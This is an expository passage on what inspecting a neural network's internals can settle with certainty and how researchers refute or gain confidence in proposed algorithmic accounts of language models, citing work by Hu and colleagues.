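Looking inside a system can settle some questions with certainty. If a unit has no outgoing weights, the network doesn't use it, even if a probe can read information from it. A network with 20 layers can't carry out a thousand consecutive steps before it answers, because each layer performs only a few operations in sequence. A network that keeps nothing between one input and the next can't contain the hidden counter that Moore's tester could never rule out. And if there are few enough possible inputs, a researcher can check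 them all, with any intervention she chooses.

She can also refute a proposed algorithm. If the algorithm requires a variable to affect the answer, but changing the corresponding activity never changes the answer, the proposal is wrong, at least for that choice of activity. Confirming an algorithm is harder, because it depends on the mapping between variables and activity and on the inputs she has tried. A language model can receive far more texts than anyone could test, so a claim about how it handles all of them is an inductive inference, even if she can inspect every weight.

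A researcher should become more confident in her account if it also holds in new conditions. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the components that carried out a task changed during training or differed between larger and smaller models, while the algorithm stayed much the same. A researcher who had described only the components would have had to start again with each model.
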